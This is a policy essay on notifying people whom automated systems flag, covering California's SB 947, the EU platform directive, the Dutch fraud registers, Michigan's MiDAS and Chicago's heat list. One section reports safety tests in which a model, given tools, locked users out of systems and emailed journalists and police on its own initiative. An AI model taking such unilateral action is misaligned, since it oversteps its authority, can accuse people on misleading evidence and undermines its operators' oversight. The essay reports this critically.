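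The enacted text of *SB 947* (GovBuddy, 2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the system's output if the human can't corroborate it or concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

When the employer announces the decision, it must also send the employee a separate notice in plain language. The notice has to include four things:

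- that the employer relied primarily on an automated system;
- that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output;
- how to contact a human for more information, and the employee's right to a description of her own data that the system used;
- that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

This would have helped the Uber drivers who received only a vague accusation of fraud. But legislators removed much of what an earlier version would have given workers. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026) describes the bill as it stood in March:

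| | March 2026 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| When it applies | System assisted the decision | Employer relied primarily on the system |
| Who has the rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Human check | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| The worker's data | A copy covering the past 12 months | A description |
| The system's output | Disclosed on request | Not required |
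| Corroborating evidence | Disclosed on request | Not required |
| Vendor and product name | Disclosed on request | Not required |
| Worker can sue for damages under the law | Yes | No such right |

Suppose software flags Dana, a warehouse worker, for theft because her badge opened the stockroom on four evenings when goods disappeared. On one of those evenings she was in hospital, and a colleague had borrowed her badge.

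Dana's manager opens the badge log, sees that it matches the software's output and dismisses her. This could count as corroboration, because the law lets the manager rely on the same data the software used. The check would show whether the software had misread the log, but not whether the log is misleading about who was there.

When most flags are wrong, it makes a large difference whether managers check them against independent evidence or recheck the same data. In the earlier benefit-fraud example, clearing four in five of the innocent people raised the share of correct flags from 15% to 48%. Managers who used independent evidence might achieve the same. If they just rechecked the same data and cleared 5% of the innocent people, the share would rise only to 16%.

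Dana then asks for the description of her data. Her employer replies that the software used her badge records and shift times for March. The law requires the description to be "meaningful" and "objective", and a court might decide that it must include the dates. Without the dates, Dana will not discover from the description that the software placed her in the stockroom while she was in hospital, though a copy of the log would show her immediately.

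The law also doesn't require the employer to show Dana her score, say how often such flags are wrong, or reconsider its decision if she finds a mistake. It sets no deadline for sending the description, and it doesn't require the employer to state the accusation. Most employees in California work "at will", which means an employer can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. Dana could learn that software was the main basis for her dismissal without learning that anyone suspected her of theft.

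California's privacy rules, which SB 947 leaves in place for the businesses they cover, may not help Dana get the output. Those rules apply when technology replaces human decision-making, while SB 947 requires a human to take part. An employer that reviews flags carefully may therefore not have to disclose the output under either law. This is odd, because Dana needs to see the evidence whether or not a manager looked at it first.

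### What employers object to

CDF Labor Law, a firm that advises employers, points out in *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) that SB 947 adds to the rules California employers already have on automated systems. The enacted law reduces this overlap by excusing employers who give its notice from giving substantially similar notices under most other state laws. Unions can also agree to waive the law in a collective agreement that provides its own protection against management by algorithm.

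Newsom's concern about unfocused notices is also reasonable. If an employer had to send a notice whenever software contributed to a decision, employees could receive so many that they stopped reading them. Limiting notices to cases where the employer relied "primarily" on the software avoids this, but the law does not define the word. An employer has an incentive to decide that a manager's opinion mattered slightly more than the software, because then it does not have to notify the employee.

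SB 947 reduces this incentive by shifting part of the burden of proof to the employer. Once someone shows in an enforcement case that the employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. This should help the state's Labor Commissioner, who can enforce the law alongside public prosecutors. But someone must first suspect that software played a part. The civil penalty of $500 per violation won't do much to deter a large company, although prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

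As with credit scores, Uber's objection that explanations help people cheat is a stronger reason to withhold the software's rules than to withhold people's own data. A driver who learns which five trips looked suspicious may be able to show that a road was closed. Dishonest drivers could still work out the rule by comparing their letters. An employer can make that harder by combining several signals, but can't rule it out without withholding the details honest drivers need to defend themselves.

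### The EU's rules for platform workers

SB 947 gives rights to employees, but many drivers are self-employed. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to the EU agency Eurofound (2026). The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive avoids this problem because its rules on algorithms protect people who work through digital platforms whether or not they are employees.

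Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system supported the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can discuss the facts with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks of the request. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

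These rights cover decisions that software supported as well as those it made alone, so a platform can't avoid giving reasons by adding a human reviewer. This largely closes the gap that Metikoš criticised, but only for platform workers and not for the staff of an ordinary warehouse. The directive also gives workers more than California's law does, because the platform must state why it acted and the worker can seek a review that may change the result. But a driver who receives the reasons on the day his account closes still loses income while he waits for the result of a review.

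Member states had until December 2, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a country does this, the directive generally doesn't bind private companies there, so drivers still have to rely on the GDPR. Most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked in Britain, which the directive doesn't cover. James Farrar of their union predicted in 2023 that the directive would be a "pointless paper tiger" unless governments enforced it, and Uber's response to the appeal ruling suggests this is a real danger.

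### Protecting witnesses and evidence

Employers have a stronger reason for secrecy when a finding depends on what other people reported. If a worker reports a manager for harassment, the manager might punish her, pressure witnesses or delete messages. Fewer people would report misconduct if the employer automatically gave their names to the person they accused.

This problem has already come up in American law. In 1999 the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, advised that an outside investigator hired by an employer to look into harassment could count as a consumer reporting agency. The suspect would then have had the same rights as a job applicant, including the right to see the report before the employer acted on it. Employers complained that this would wreck investigations, and in 2003 Congress created an exclusion for them.

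The exclusion covers reports to an employer about suspected misconduct at work, or about compliance with the law or the employer's existing written policies. The employer doesn't have to warn the employee or ask her permission. If it takes adverse action based on the report, it must afterwards give her a summary of the report's "nature and substance". It doesn't have to reveal sources the investigator used only for an investigative report, which the Fair Credit Reporting Act defines as one based on interviews about someone's character, reputation or way of life.

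An employee suspected of theft is therefore entitled to less disclosure than a job applicant with an unfavourable background check. The employee usually has more to lose, but she also has more opportunity to interfere with the evidence.

Separating what an employee is accused of from who made the accusation is a good starting point. Suppose a colleague told an outside investigator that Dana had been stealing from the stockroom. Dana needs to know that she is accused of taking goods on four particular evenings, but she can probably answer without knowing who reported her, for example by proving that she was in hospital on one of those evenings.

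Sometimes the details identify the witness. If a manager allegedly threatened an employee when the two were alone in a lift, he will know who complained once he learns the time and place. Withholding those details protects the complainant's identity but leaves the manager with an accusation he can't answer. The employer may then have to either ask the complainant to accept being identified, with protection against retaliation, or find evidence that doesn't depend on her. An independent person could also question her and test her account, though the manager would have to trust that person to ask the right questions.

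Software findings often rely on records such as badge logs, with no confidential witness who could face retaliation or stop cooperating if the employee saw the evidence. When the data includes other people, such as customers who complained about a driver, the employer can often remove their names. SB 947 requires this in any description the employer gives the employee. An employer should therefore have to say which person or piece of evidence it is protecting. Otherwise, it could cite confidentiality to withhold ordinary records.

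Concern about evidence is mostly a reason to delay disclosure. The employer can copy Dana's messages and the badge log before telling her anything, so she can't destroy them. It may need longer if it still has to interview her colleagues or watch for another theft. The best time to show her the summary seems to be when the investigation is finished and the employer is deciding whether to dismiss her, because the danger is much smaller by then. The American exclusion, however, lets the employer wait until after the decision. The Amsterdam court also gave weight to whether a driver had been able to speak before the decision.

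The exclusion could become much wider as employers monitor their staff more. A vendor that constantly scores employees on how well they follow company policy might argue that every score is part of a compliance investigation. A court might hold that watching everybody all the time is not an investigation. Congress was thinking of harassment complaints and theft, where secrecy has an obvious purpose, and it is hard to see what purpose it would serve for a weekly productivity score.

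### Should the AI system tell the employee itself?

An AI agent that reads messages and badge records might notice Dana's hospital appointment before any manager does. If it can send email, it could write to her. This would be quick, and it might save her job if her employer did not intend to ask for her side.

But the agent can't tell from the log whether the police have asked the employer to wait, or whether Dana's colleague is afraid of her. If it warned every employee whose guilt it doubted, it would also warn some thieves. And an employer that couldn't predict when the agent would contact employees might stop giving it records that could clear them.

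Anthropic published an example in May 2025, in its safety report on the model Claude Opus 4. In invented test scenarios, researchers gave the model evidence of serious wrongdoing, tools such as email, and instructions to act boldly or take initiative. The model often took bold action, sometimes locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that such action could go wrong if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

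The tests concerned disclosure to outsiders, which is worse for the person accused than a private message. If the evidence had been real but misleading, people would have been accused before anyone asked them about it. The tests don't show how often a model would disclose findings to outsiders in ordinary office work, because the researchers set up extreme situations and encouraged bold action.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that discourage such independence. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, distinguishes the people whose instructions Claude follows from everyone else its work affects. Claude should care about the wellbeing of those other people and be honest with them, but it does not represent them. Under the constitution, Claude should also rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because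 Anthropic doesn't think Claude's judgment is good enough.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should help prevent imminent harm to users or anyone else, but they must not act on their own to do so, for example by notifying the authorities or contacting another person directly. The Spec also restricts how models respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people. Neither company gives people under investigation a general right to learn from the model what it has found.

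This seems right for a model acting on its own initiative, but it leaves Dana dependent on her employer. The agent can still help her through the report it writes. The report should include the hospital appointment if the agent finds it, and should state that the log shows only whose badge opened the door and that nobody has spoken to Dana. The agent can also refuse to write a report that omits these points. An employer may ignore them, but it would still have a written record of them.

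Dana might also ask the agent whether it is investigating her. Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with everyone it deals with, so Claude should not tell her there is no investigation. It can decline to answer, but if it says "no" to colleagues who are not under investigation and "I can't discuss that" to her, she will work out the truth. Icelandic officials faced the same problem when they considered phoning only people with a dangerous gene variant. The employer can avoid this problem by having the agent give every employee the same answer and the name of a person to ask.

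Dana's position changes if the employer has the agent interview her. She is then a user as well as the person investigated, and Anthropic's constitution gives users some protections that an employer can't remove. Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can seek help elsewhere, and should not deceive them in ways that damage their interests. These protections don't require Claude to reveal the evidence. An employee may therefore have less protection when an agent reads her messages in the background than when it questions her openly.

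The employer can avoid most of these difficulties by authorising the disclosure in advance. After it has saved the records and spoken to any witnesses, it could have the agent send Dana the four dates and ask where she was. A manager would then get her answer with the flag, and could check one hospital appointment before deciding whether to dismiss her.

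## Tax and welfare: fraud lists in the Netherlands and Michigan

For eight years the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, kept a register of possible fraud without telling the people in it, and the register harmed some of them. Michigan's unemployment agency sent notices to the people it accused, but many went to online accounts that their owners had stopped using. Both systems were crude by today's standards. The Dutch one was mostly a database that staff filled in, and Michigan's followed fixed rules. But much better software would not have solved the main problem, which was what officials told people and when.

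### How people got into the Dutch register

The register was called Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), or "fraud signalling facility". It ran from 2012 until February 27, 2020, and took over records from an older database called Dagboek PIT. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), the Dutch data protection regulator, counted half a million signals in it on at least 244,273 people. Some of the signals were from as early as 2000.

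The Belastingdienst's *Burgers informeren over hun FSV-registratie en de reden daarvan*, its own account of the affair, explains how people got into the register. Staff could add someone whose tax return or benefit application looked odd, someone another citizen had reported, or someone in a group they were studying, such as musicians or owners of web shops. They also used it to log requests from other public bodies. If a municipality asked about a woman's income to decide on her benefit claim, she could end up in a fraud register although nobody suspected her of anything. These were the most common reasons:

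| Reason for the entry | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deduction for healthcare costs | 48,796 |
| Mismatch in wages or wage tax | 28,161 |
| Deduction for gifts | 19,995 |
| Request for information from a municipality | 14,259 |
| Other personal deductions | 14,163 |

Many people on the register seem to have noticed no effect. For others, being listed led officials to check their tax returns by hand or to refuse to take part in a debt settlement, in which creditors agree to accept less than the full amount. Someone in debt would have heard about the refusal but not necessarily about the register. If she didn't know she was listed, she could not have offered receipts for her healthcare costs.

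When an investigation cleared people, officials often failed to record this in FSV, so the suspicion remained. Those people could have pointed out the mistake if they had known about the register.

The regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million in April 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022) lists six violations. The largest part of the fine, €1 million, was for having no legal basis for the register, and another €750,000 was for incorrect and outdated information. None of the six violations was a failure to tell people they were on the register, perhaps because the register should not have existed without a legal basis.

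### Letters without a reason

In January 2021 the Dutch parliament asked the government to tell people that they had been in FSV. The tax authority sent the first 202,011 letters between March 30 and June 16. It had asked for extra time, partly because it expected many people to write back and ask for their data.

The Belastingdienst's standard letter, *Uw gegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, began with an apology for letting too many employees see the data, keeping it too long, and including some that should never have been there. It mentioned the refused debt settlements and invited recipients to report any harm, but did not tell them why they had been in the register. To find out, they had to request their data, at first only by post.

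So the woman whose municipality had asked about her income got the same letter as someone suspected of inventing deductions. She learned that she had been in a fraud register, but not that her entry was harmless. The tax authority did explain that an entry didn't mean someone had committed fraud. This was true, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that staff had ticked a box marked "fraud" for 46.9% of the signals in the table on tax returns, which made the explanation less reassuring. People who didn't know what their entry was or who had used it also found it hard to say whether it had harmed them.

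In April 2021 parliament asked the government to also tell people why its tax officials had suspected them. Staff had typed the reasons into free-text fields, if they had recorded them at all. Reading every entry would have taken about 25,000 hours, so the tax authority used software to search the text for 3,848 keywords and had people examine the roughly one-fifth of entries that remained. The letters giving reasons had nearly 450 possible versions and went out between September 2021 and September 2023.

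Some of the reasons explained very little. In 17,641 letters, the reason was "Dagboek PIT", the name of the older database, so the letters in effect told people they were on a list because they had been on an earlier one. After more research, the authority found a proper reason for only 2,124 of these entries. The other explanations included that staff had mistakenly recorded signals under a certain project name, and that the authority could not say which public body had asked about the person.

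More than 270,000 people received at least one letter. By April 2023, 14,251 had asked to see their data, and by September, 6,310 had reported possible harm and 513 had complained. The many recipients who did none of these things were not necessarily satisfied. Someone may not connect a letter from 2021 with a debt settlement that fell through in 2015. After the authority had sent all the letters, one of the most common questions to its helpline was still why the caller was in FSV.

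Parliament also wanted people to know who else had received their data. An apology to the person investigated doesn't correct records held by other organisations. The Belastingdienst's *Rapportage Meldpunt FSV-Gegevensdeling* (2024) reports that emails to outside organisations had included FSV information on 510 people. The tax authority found no sign that these organisations had acted on the information, but could not rule out that staff had shared more.

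### The childcare benefits scandal

The childcare benefits scandal was a separate case from FSV and did far more damage to individual families. Dutch officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay their childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The parents knew they had lost the money, but many could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong.

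The scandal involved a separate risk model, which scored benefit applications so that officials could check the riskiest ones by hand. FSV held suspicions from any source. The scandal and FSV overlapped, as 9,511 FSV entries were about parents who seemed to have claimed more hours of childcare than they were entitled to. Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher, reports that victims of the scandal were in the register, and the tax authority wrote a separate version of its letter for people who had applied to the agency that compensates victims.

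The largest group of entries in the FSV register came from tax returns, and an entry doesn't show that the risk model had selected the person listed. A parent affected by both systems needed to know why the model had selected her application and why an official had put her in the register, but she could learn only the second from the FSV letters.

### SyRI and the reports nobody had to mention

Three weeks before FSV closed, a Dutch court struck down the law behind another system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie). The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how public bodies combined their records on people's work, taxes, property, housing and much else. The software gave each person points for risk indicators, with more points for rarer ones. If the total passed a cutoff, an analyst looked for false positives, and the minister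 could then issue a "risk report", a finding that the person was worth investigating.

One example from the law's history was a person who rents several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. They may be running an undeclared business or restoring old cars, and investigators could start to find out which with one conversation.

The government announced each SyRI project in its official gazette, but the law didn't require anyone to tell residents that the project included their data or that a risk report about them existed. They would find out only if an investigation followed. Reports stayed in a register for up to two years, and people could ask whether they were in it, but without knowing about a report they had little reason to ask.

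The government kept the risk model secret even from the court, because it thought people would otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said SyRI used a simple decision tree and no self-learning software, but the judges said they could not check this.

The court accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify linking people's records, but held that the law violated the right to private life because it lacked sufficient safeguards. A risk report significantly affected someone even if no penalty followed, since several agencies could use it and the police could ask for it. The court found it "difficult to comprehend how a data subject could be able to defend themselves" against such a report. It was also concerned that people without a risk report could not check whether the government had handled their data properly. Officials had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts,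 which created a risk of bias that nobody outside could examine.

The court treated the failure to notify people as one of several defects, along with the secret model, the amount of data and the lack of independent review beforehand. It did not rule that everyone with a risk report must be notified, and it suggested that other safeguards might make up for some of the secrecy. A government could therefore try to keep its flags secret and let an independent body inspect the model. The inspectors might find a bias against poor neighbourhoods, but they wouldn't learn that the garages belonged to the person's brother. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that brought the case.

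### Ten days to answer in Michigan

Michigan's system, MiDAS, decided fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan wrote in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020) that the system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS compared what people said when they claimed unemployment benefits with what their employers reported, and sent the claimants a questionnaire if the two didn't match.

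The software's arithmetic often caused the mismatch. People claimed benefits by the week, but employers reported wages by the quarter, and MiDAS spread those wages evenly over all the weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would spread her wages over all 13 weeks, at $500 a week, so she would appear to have hidden $500 in every week she claimed.

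An earlier ruling in the same case, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, describes what claimants alleged happened next. The questionnaire had a yes-or-no question about whether the person had intentionally given false information, but did not explain why the agency suspected her. If she didn't reply within ten days, the system classified her as having deliberately lied. MiDAS also looked back six years, so many of the people it accused no longer received benefits and had no reason to log in to their accounts. The claimants said that nothing else alerted them to the questionnaire.

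The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of four times the amount. Someone with a supposed overpayment of $3,000 owed $15,000 before interest. She had 30 days to appeal, and after that the agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

Teddy Broe missed the agency's messages because he had stopped using his online account when his benefits ended, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). By the time he wrote to appeal, the agency had assessed more than $8,000 against him, and it took his tax refunds the following month. Grant Bauserman did see his notice, which demanded $19,910, and protested on time. Six months later, the agency took his tax refund before it had properly considered what he had sent. It eventually concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits. Both men got their money back, but Bauserman's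 case shows that a prompt reply is of little use if the agency collects the money before properly considering that reply.

### How often MiDAS was wrong

Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the best-known figure, that 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. That figure comes from a partial review in which, according to Bridge Michigan, the state examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and confirmed fraud in 1,462.

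The full review was somewhat less damning. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives these results for people who had not appealed:

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Total | 62,784 | about 70% |

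The computer's findings therefore had a positive predictive value of 15%, the same as in the invented benefit fraud example near the start. Investigators were wrong less often, but still nearly half the time, and they may have handled different kinds of cases.

After a reversal, the agency no longer considered the person a fraudster, though she might still have had to repay something. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received too much but hadn't intended to cheat. A few months earlier, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) had linked 72% of the reversals among the investigators' cases to averaged wages, which sounds more like the agency's mistake than the claimants'. Both statements could be right, because they cover different sets of cases.

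People had resolved only 4,955 cases by appealing. They had not appealed the other 62,784, and about 70% of those findings turned out to be wrong. An official who took the lack of an appeal as a sign of guilt would usually have been mistaken.

### Sending a notice and receiving one

Michigan's unemployment agency stopped using a computer to decide fraud cases in August 2015. State auditors still wanted the agency to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In January 2017 the governor signed a law banning fraud findings without human review, the Associated Press (2017) reported. To settle a federal lawsuit, the agency also agreed to send fraud findings by post as well as email, write clearer forms, and not collect money while an appeal was pending, according to the Michigan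 Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017).

In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could seek damages for having their property taken without meaningful notice or a hearing. The vote was 4–3, and the decision affected about 40,000 workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022). The court let the case go ahead but did not rule on the notices. The state agreed to settle for $20 million that October.

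A federal appeals court was less sympathetic to four other claimants in 2023. *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) notes that the agency had sent each of them a questionnaire and two notices before it took any money, usually long before. The notices named the employer and the weeks in question, and explained how to protest. Without deciding whether this was adequate, the judges granted two supervisors immunity because no earlier case had clearly established that it was inadequate.

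One of the four, Patti Jo Cahoo, had alleged that she learned of the fraud finding only when she applied for benefits again in 2015, and that she later lost her home. Her account could be true even if the agency sent everything it said it sent, because she may not have seen it, and people can't respond to a notice they haven't seen. If courts consider only what an agency sent, the agency has little reason to find out how many people read it.

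### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing or unclear, and under MiDAS it fell on the claimant. She had ten days to answer an accusation that the agency hadn't explained. She also had to show that she had not meant to deceive anyone, which is much harder than showing how many hours she worked.

Someone who applies for a benefit should normally have to show that she qualifies, because she knows her own circumstances and the agency can't investigate every application from scratch. But when the agency accuses her of fraud, it is proposing to punish her, so it should have to prove both that the information she gave was false and that she knew it.

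The agency was also often better placed than the claimant to get the evidence. In the example, it could have asked the woman's employer which weeks she had worked. In the 2017 settlement, the agency agreed to make sure it could match wage records to particular weeks. That alone might prevent many false accusations without any claimant having to write a letter.

Delay makes a finding harder to prove or disprove. Someone who is asked about her medical expenses within a few months can probably find the receipts. Some of the Dutch letters arrived about 20 years after the original signal, when even the tax authority could not reconstruct what it had suspected. An agency that can no longer support an old finding should delete it rather than expect the person to disprove it.

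### A notice that people can use

The woman in the Michigan example could have cleared up the mistake quickly with a better notice. In it, the agency would explain that it had divided the $6,500 her employer reported for the quarter by 13 weeks, and therefore thought she had earned $500 a week while claiming benefits. It would ask when she had stopped working and offer to check the date with her employer. It would also promise to have someone read her answer before taking any money, and ask about a possible overpayment without accusing her of lying.

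This would do little to help a dishonest claimant, because she can't alter wage records that her employer has already sent. As with credit scores, the fear of gaming is a better reason to hide the cutoff than to hide her data from her. An agency may still need to delay a notice when the claimant controls the evidence, for example if it suspects that she secretly lives with a partner.

Each weakness in a notice reduces the number of people it helps. Suppose an agency wrongly flags 1,000 people. If 40% see the notice, half of those understand what the agency suspects, and half of those reply in time with evidence, only 100 clear their names:

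| Change to the notice (cumulative) | See it | Understand it | Reply in time | People cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| Also send it by post | 90% | 50% | 50% | 225 |
| Explain the reason | 90% | 90% | 50% | 405 |
| Allow 30 days instead of ten | 90% | 90% | 80% | 648 |

These percentages are invented, but even with the best notice in the table, 352 innocent people haven't cleared themselves. An agency that gets no reply should therefore try to reach the person another way and check the facts itself. It may have to stop a current payment if it can't confirm that she still qualifies, but her failure to reply is not evidence of fraud.

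### Being told that software chose you

European benefit claimants still can't be sure they will learn that an algorithm selected them. The GDPR's right to an explanation covers automated decisions, but an agency can argue that a flag only prompts an official to review the case and is not itself a decision. The Hague court left open whether a SyRI risk report was an automated decision. The later SCHUFA ruling on credit scores should help claimants if officials draw strongly on the flag. Claimants probably can't rely on the AI Act's right to an explanation yet.

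The Dutch government keeps a public register of the algorithms its agencies use. A claimant can look up whether her municipality uses one, but not whether it selected her. In March 2026, well after FSV, the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, was still reassessing how the tax authority organises its privacy work, under what it calls intensified supervision (*Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

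Telling claimants more would take little effort. When officials write to ask for bank statements, they could add a sentence explaining whether the check is random, follows a tip or comes from a risk score, unless this would expose an informant. Without that explanation, someone whom the software selects three years in a row may assume it is bad luck and never ask whether her file contains a mistake.

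## Police and security lists: late notice, secrecy and harm from being told

Benefit claimants often never learn that software picked them out, but police in Chicago told some people in person. In July 2013 a police commander, Barbara West, went to the homes of about two dozen people whom a computer analysis had placed among the residents most likely to shoot somebody or get shot. One of them, Robert McDaniel, says the visit led people in his neighbourhood to shoot him.

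### How people got onto Chicago's list

The police called their list the Strategic Subject List, and officers nicknamed it the "heat list". Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) explain in *Predictions put into practice* that the first version used only two numbers, a person's first-degree and second-degree links to homicide victims, where a link meant being arrested together. If the police had arrested Al with Ben, and Ben was later murdered, Al had one first-degree link. If they had also arrested Al with Carl, and Carl with a man who was later murdered, Al had a second-degree link too. The model counted links from the past five years, gave recent ones more weight, and raised the estimated risk faster as links added up.

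The first version therefore estimated how likely someone was to die, not whether they were dangerous. The police still treated the 426 people on it as "persons of interest".

Listed people would have struggled to find out why they were on the list. Police officials gave the *Chicago Tribune* a much longer set of factors, including criminal records, parole status and drug arrests. Some of these factors may have come from the staff who reviewed the computer's list and changed who was on it. The police later refused to publish the ten variables used in a newer version of the list because the technology was proprietary, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*.

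### A warning and an offer of help

*Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*, Gorner's August 2013 report in the *Tribune*, describes the visits. West warned people that the police would come down hard on any further crime, even a petty one. Christopher Mallette, from a criminal justice college in New York, then offered job training, drug counselling or help with housing. If the person was out, West and Mallette spoke to relatives and left a letter. Mallette said two or three people had thanked them.

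Some people on the list were in real danger. Jacobi Herring, a 21-year-old on the list, was shot dead that August on his way home from a party. The police had probably not told him he was on it, because they had so far visited people only in West's district, Austin, and he lived elsewhere. But it isn't clear that a warning would have saved him, since his father said they talked about him getting shot "all the time". Help moving away might have been more useful to him than learning he was on the list.

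The visits also differed from a medical warning, such as news of a genetic risk, because they could leave people legally worse off. Under police rules, someone who had been visited could face harsher charges at their next arrest, even if they had never been convicted of a crime.

### Did the list prevent shootings?

Saunders and her co-authors evaluated the list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. The police would not choose at random whom to put on it, so the researchers built a comparison group from 17,754 people who had at least one link to a homicide victim but were not on the list. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrests and risk score, which left the equivalent of 273 well-matched people. The listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, and the researchers adjusted for that.

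Over the next year, the listed people were no less likely to be homicide or shooting victims than the comparison group. They were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, but this figure is based on nine listed people and five in the comparison group. The police told the researchers that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. The list may therefore have helped them solve cases, or officers may have focused on listed people and overlooked similar people who weren't on it. Saunders and colleagues thought the list was unlikely to have provoked more shootings, but they couldn't rule it out.

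Three of the 426 listed people (0.7%) died by homicide that year, which was 233 times the rate among residents without a criminal record. In total, 29 (6.8%) were shooting victims or were arrested for a shooting. According to its developers, a later version did much better, with 29% of its top 400 people involved in gun violence within 18 months.

The evaluation provides almost no evidence on whether the warnings worked. Only one of the city's 22 police districts made formal visits, so fewer than 5% of listed people could have received a visit. In the other districts, officers mostly just contacted listed people more often, without clear instructions about what to say.

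### Robert McDaniel's account

McDaniel was 22 when West came to his door, and his only conviction was for a misdemeanour. He was probably on the list because a childhood friend who had once been arrested with him over marijuana was later killed. Two officers waited on the porch while West spoke to him inside. Gorner reports that McDaniel was already afraid his neighbours would think he was an informer.

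Years later he told a reporter the rest of the story, in The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021). Police kept turning up at the shop where he worked, and friends stopped talking to him. He agreed to appear in a German documentary about predictive policing, hoping to clear his name, but the cameras made people more suspicious. Some men from the neighbourhood asked if he was informing. He said he was only trying to get off the list and didn't know how he had got on it. A day or two later, somebody in a passing car shot him in the knee. In August 2020 two gunmen shot at him in an alley near his home, and he again blamed the rumour that he was an informant.

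Much of this account depends on McDaniel's word. The Verge could not confirm the first shooting from police records, because the police release those only to people who can give a date and place, and McDaniel couldn't remember the date. There is video of the second shooting. The film crew, the newspaper interviews and the continued police attention may also have contributed to the rumour, so it would be wrong to blame the visit alone. But Gorner recorded McDaniel's fear in 2013, before either shooting, so McDaniel did not invent this explanation afterwards.

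The trials of genetic disclosure measured distress after private conversations, so they would have missed a danger like this one. McDaniel's neighbours could see that the police had visited him but couldn't hear what they said. He couldn't explain the visit convincingly, because the police had told him that he was at risk without telling him enough about why. The police could have asked him to meet a social worker somewhere else, without uniformed officers, and explained that he was on the list because of his friend's death.

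### Who else could see the scores

By July 2018, Chicago police had given risk scores to 399,412 people. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) explains that later versions of the risk model covered everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years. These versions used facts such as age at latest arrest, weapons arrests, and whether the person had been shot. Someone who had been shot but had no arrests received no score, so the system left out some of the people in most danger.

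Nearly all of these people heard nothing, but every police officer could look up their scores. In 2015 officers began mentioning the scores in arrest reports. The county sheriff, prosecutors and the mayor's office also received some scores, although senior police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access.

Many officers misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander guessed that 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, while the police's own data identified 16.3% as gang members. The scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019. The models counted arrests whether or not they led to convictions, so a person could keep a score based on a crime they had been acquitted of.

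The police ended the programme on November 1, 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General recommended deleting the scores and cutting off other agencies' access, but did not recommend telling the people who had been scored.

### When telling a suspect defeats the investigation

Chicago had little reason to hide a score from someone it wanted to warn. The police have a much stronger reason for secrecy when they are listening to a suspect's phone, because she will stop using it if they tell her. An employer can copy a badge log before speaking to an employee, but the police need to record conversations that haven't happened yet. Warning the suspect might also endanger an informant or let her accomplices escape.

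American law deals with this by delaying the notice. Under a 1968 federal statute, investigators generally need a judge's order to tap a phone in a criminal case. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it. Within 90 days of the end of the tap, the judge must have a notice sent to the people named in the order, giving the dates and stating whether investigators intercepted anything. The judge can postpone the notice for good cause, and can also notify other people whose calls were recorded.

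A wiretapped person doesn't learn from the notice why the police suspected her. She can ask the judge to let her see the wiretap application and hear the recordings, and if prosecutors want to use the recordings at trial, they must give her the application and the order beforehand. If the police found nothing, she has no charge to answer, but she can still complain that they had no good reason to listen. People in this position have the best grounds for complaint, and without the notice they would be the least likely to find out about the wiretap.

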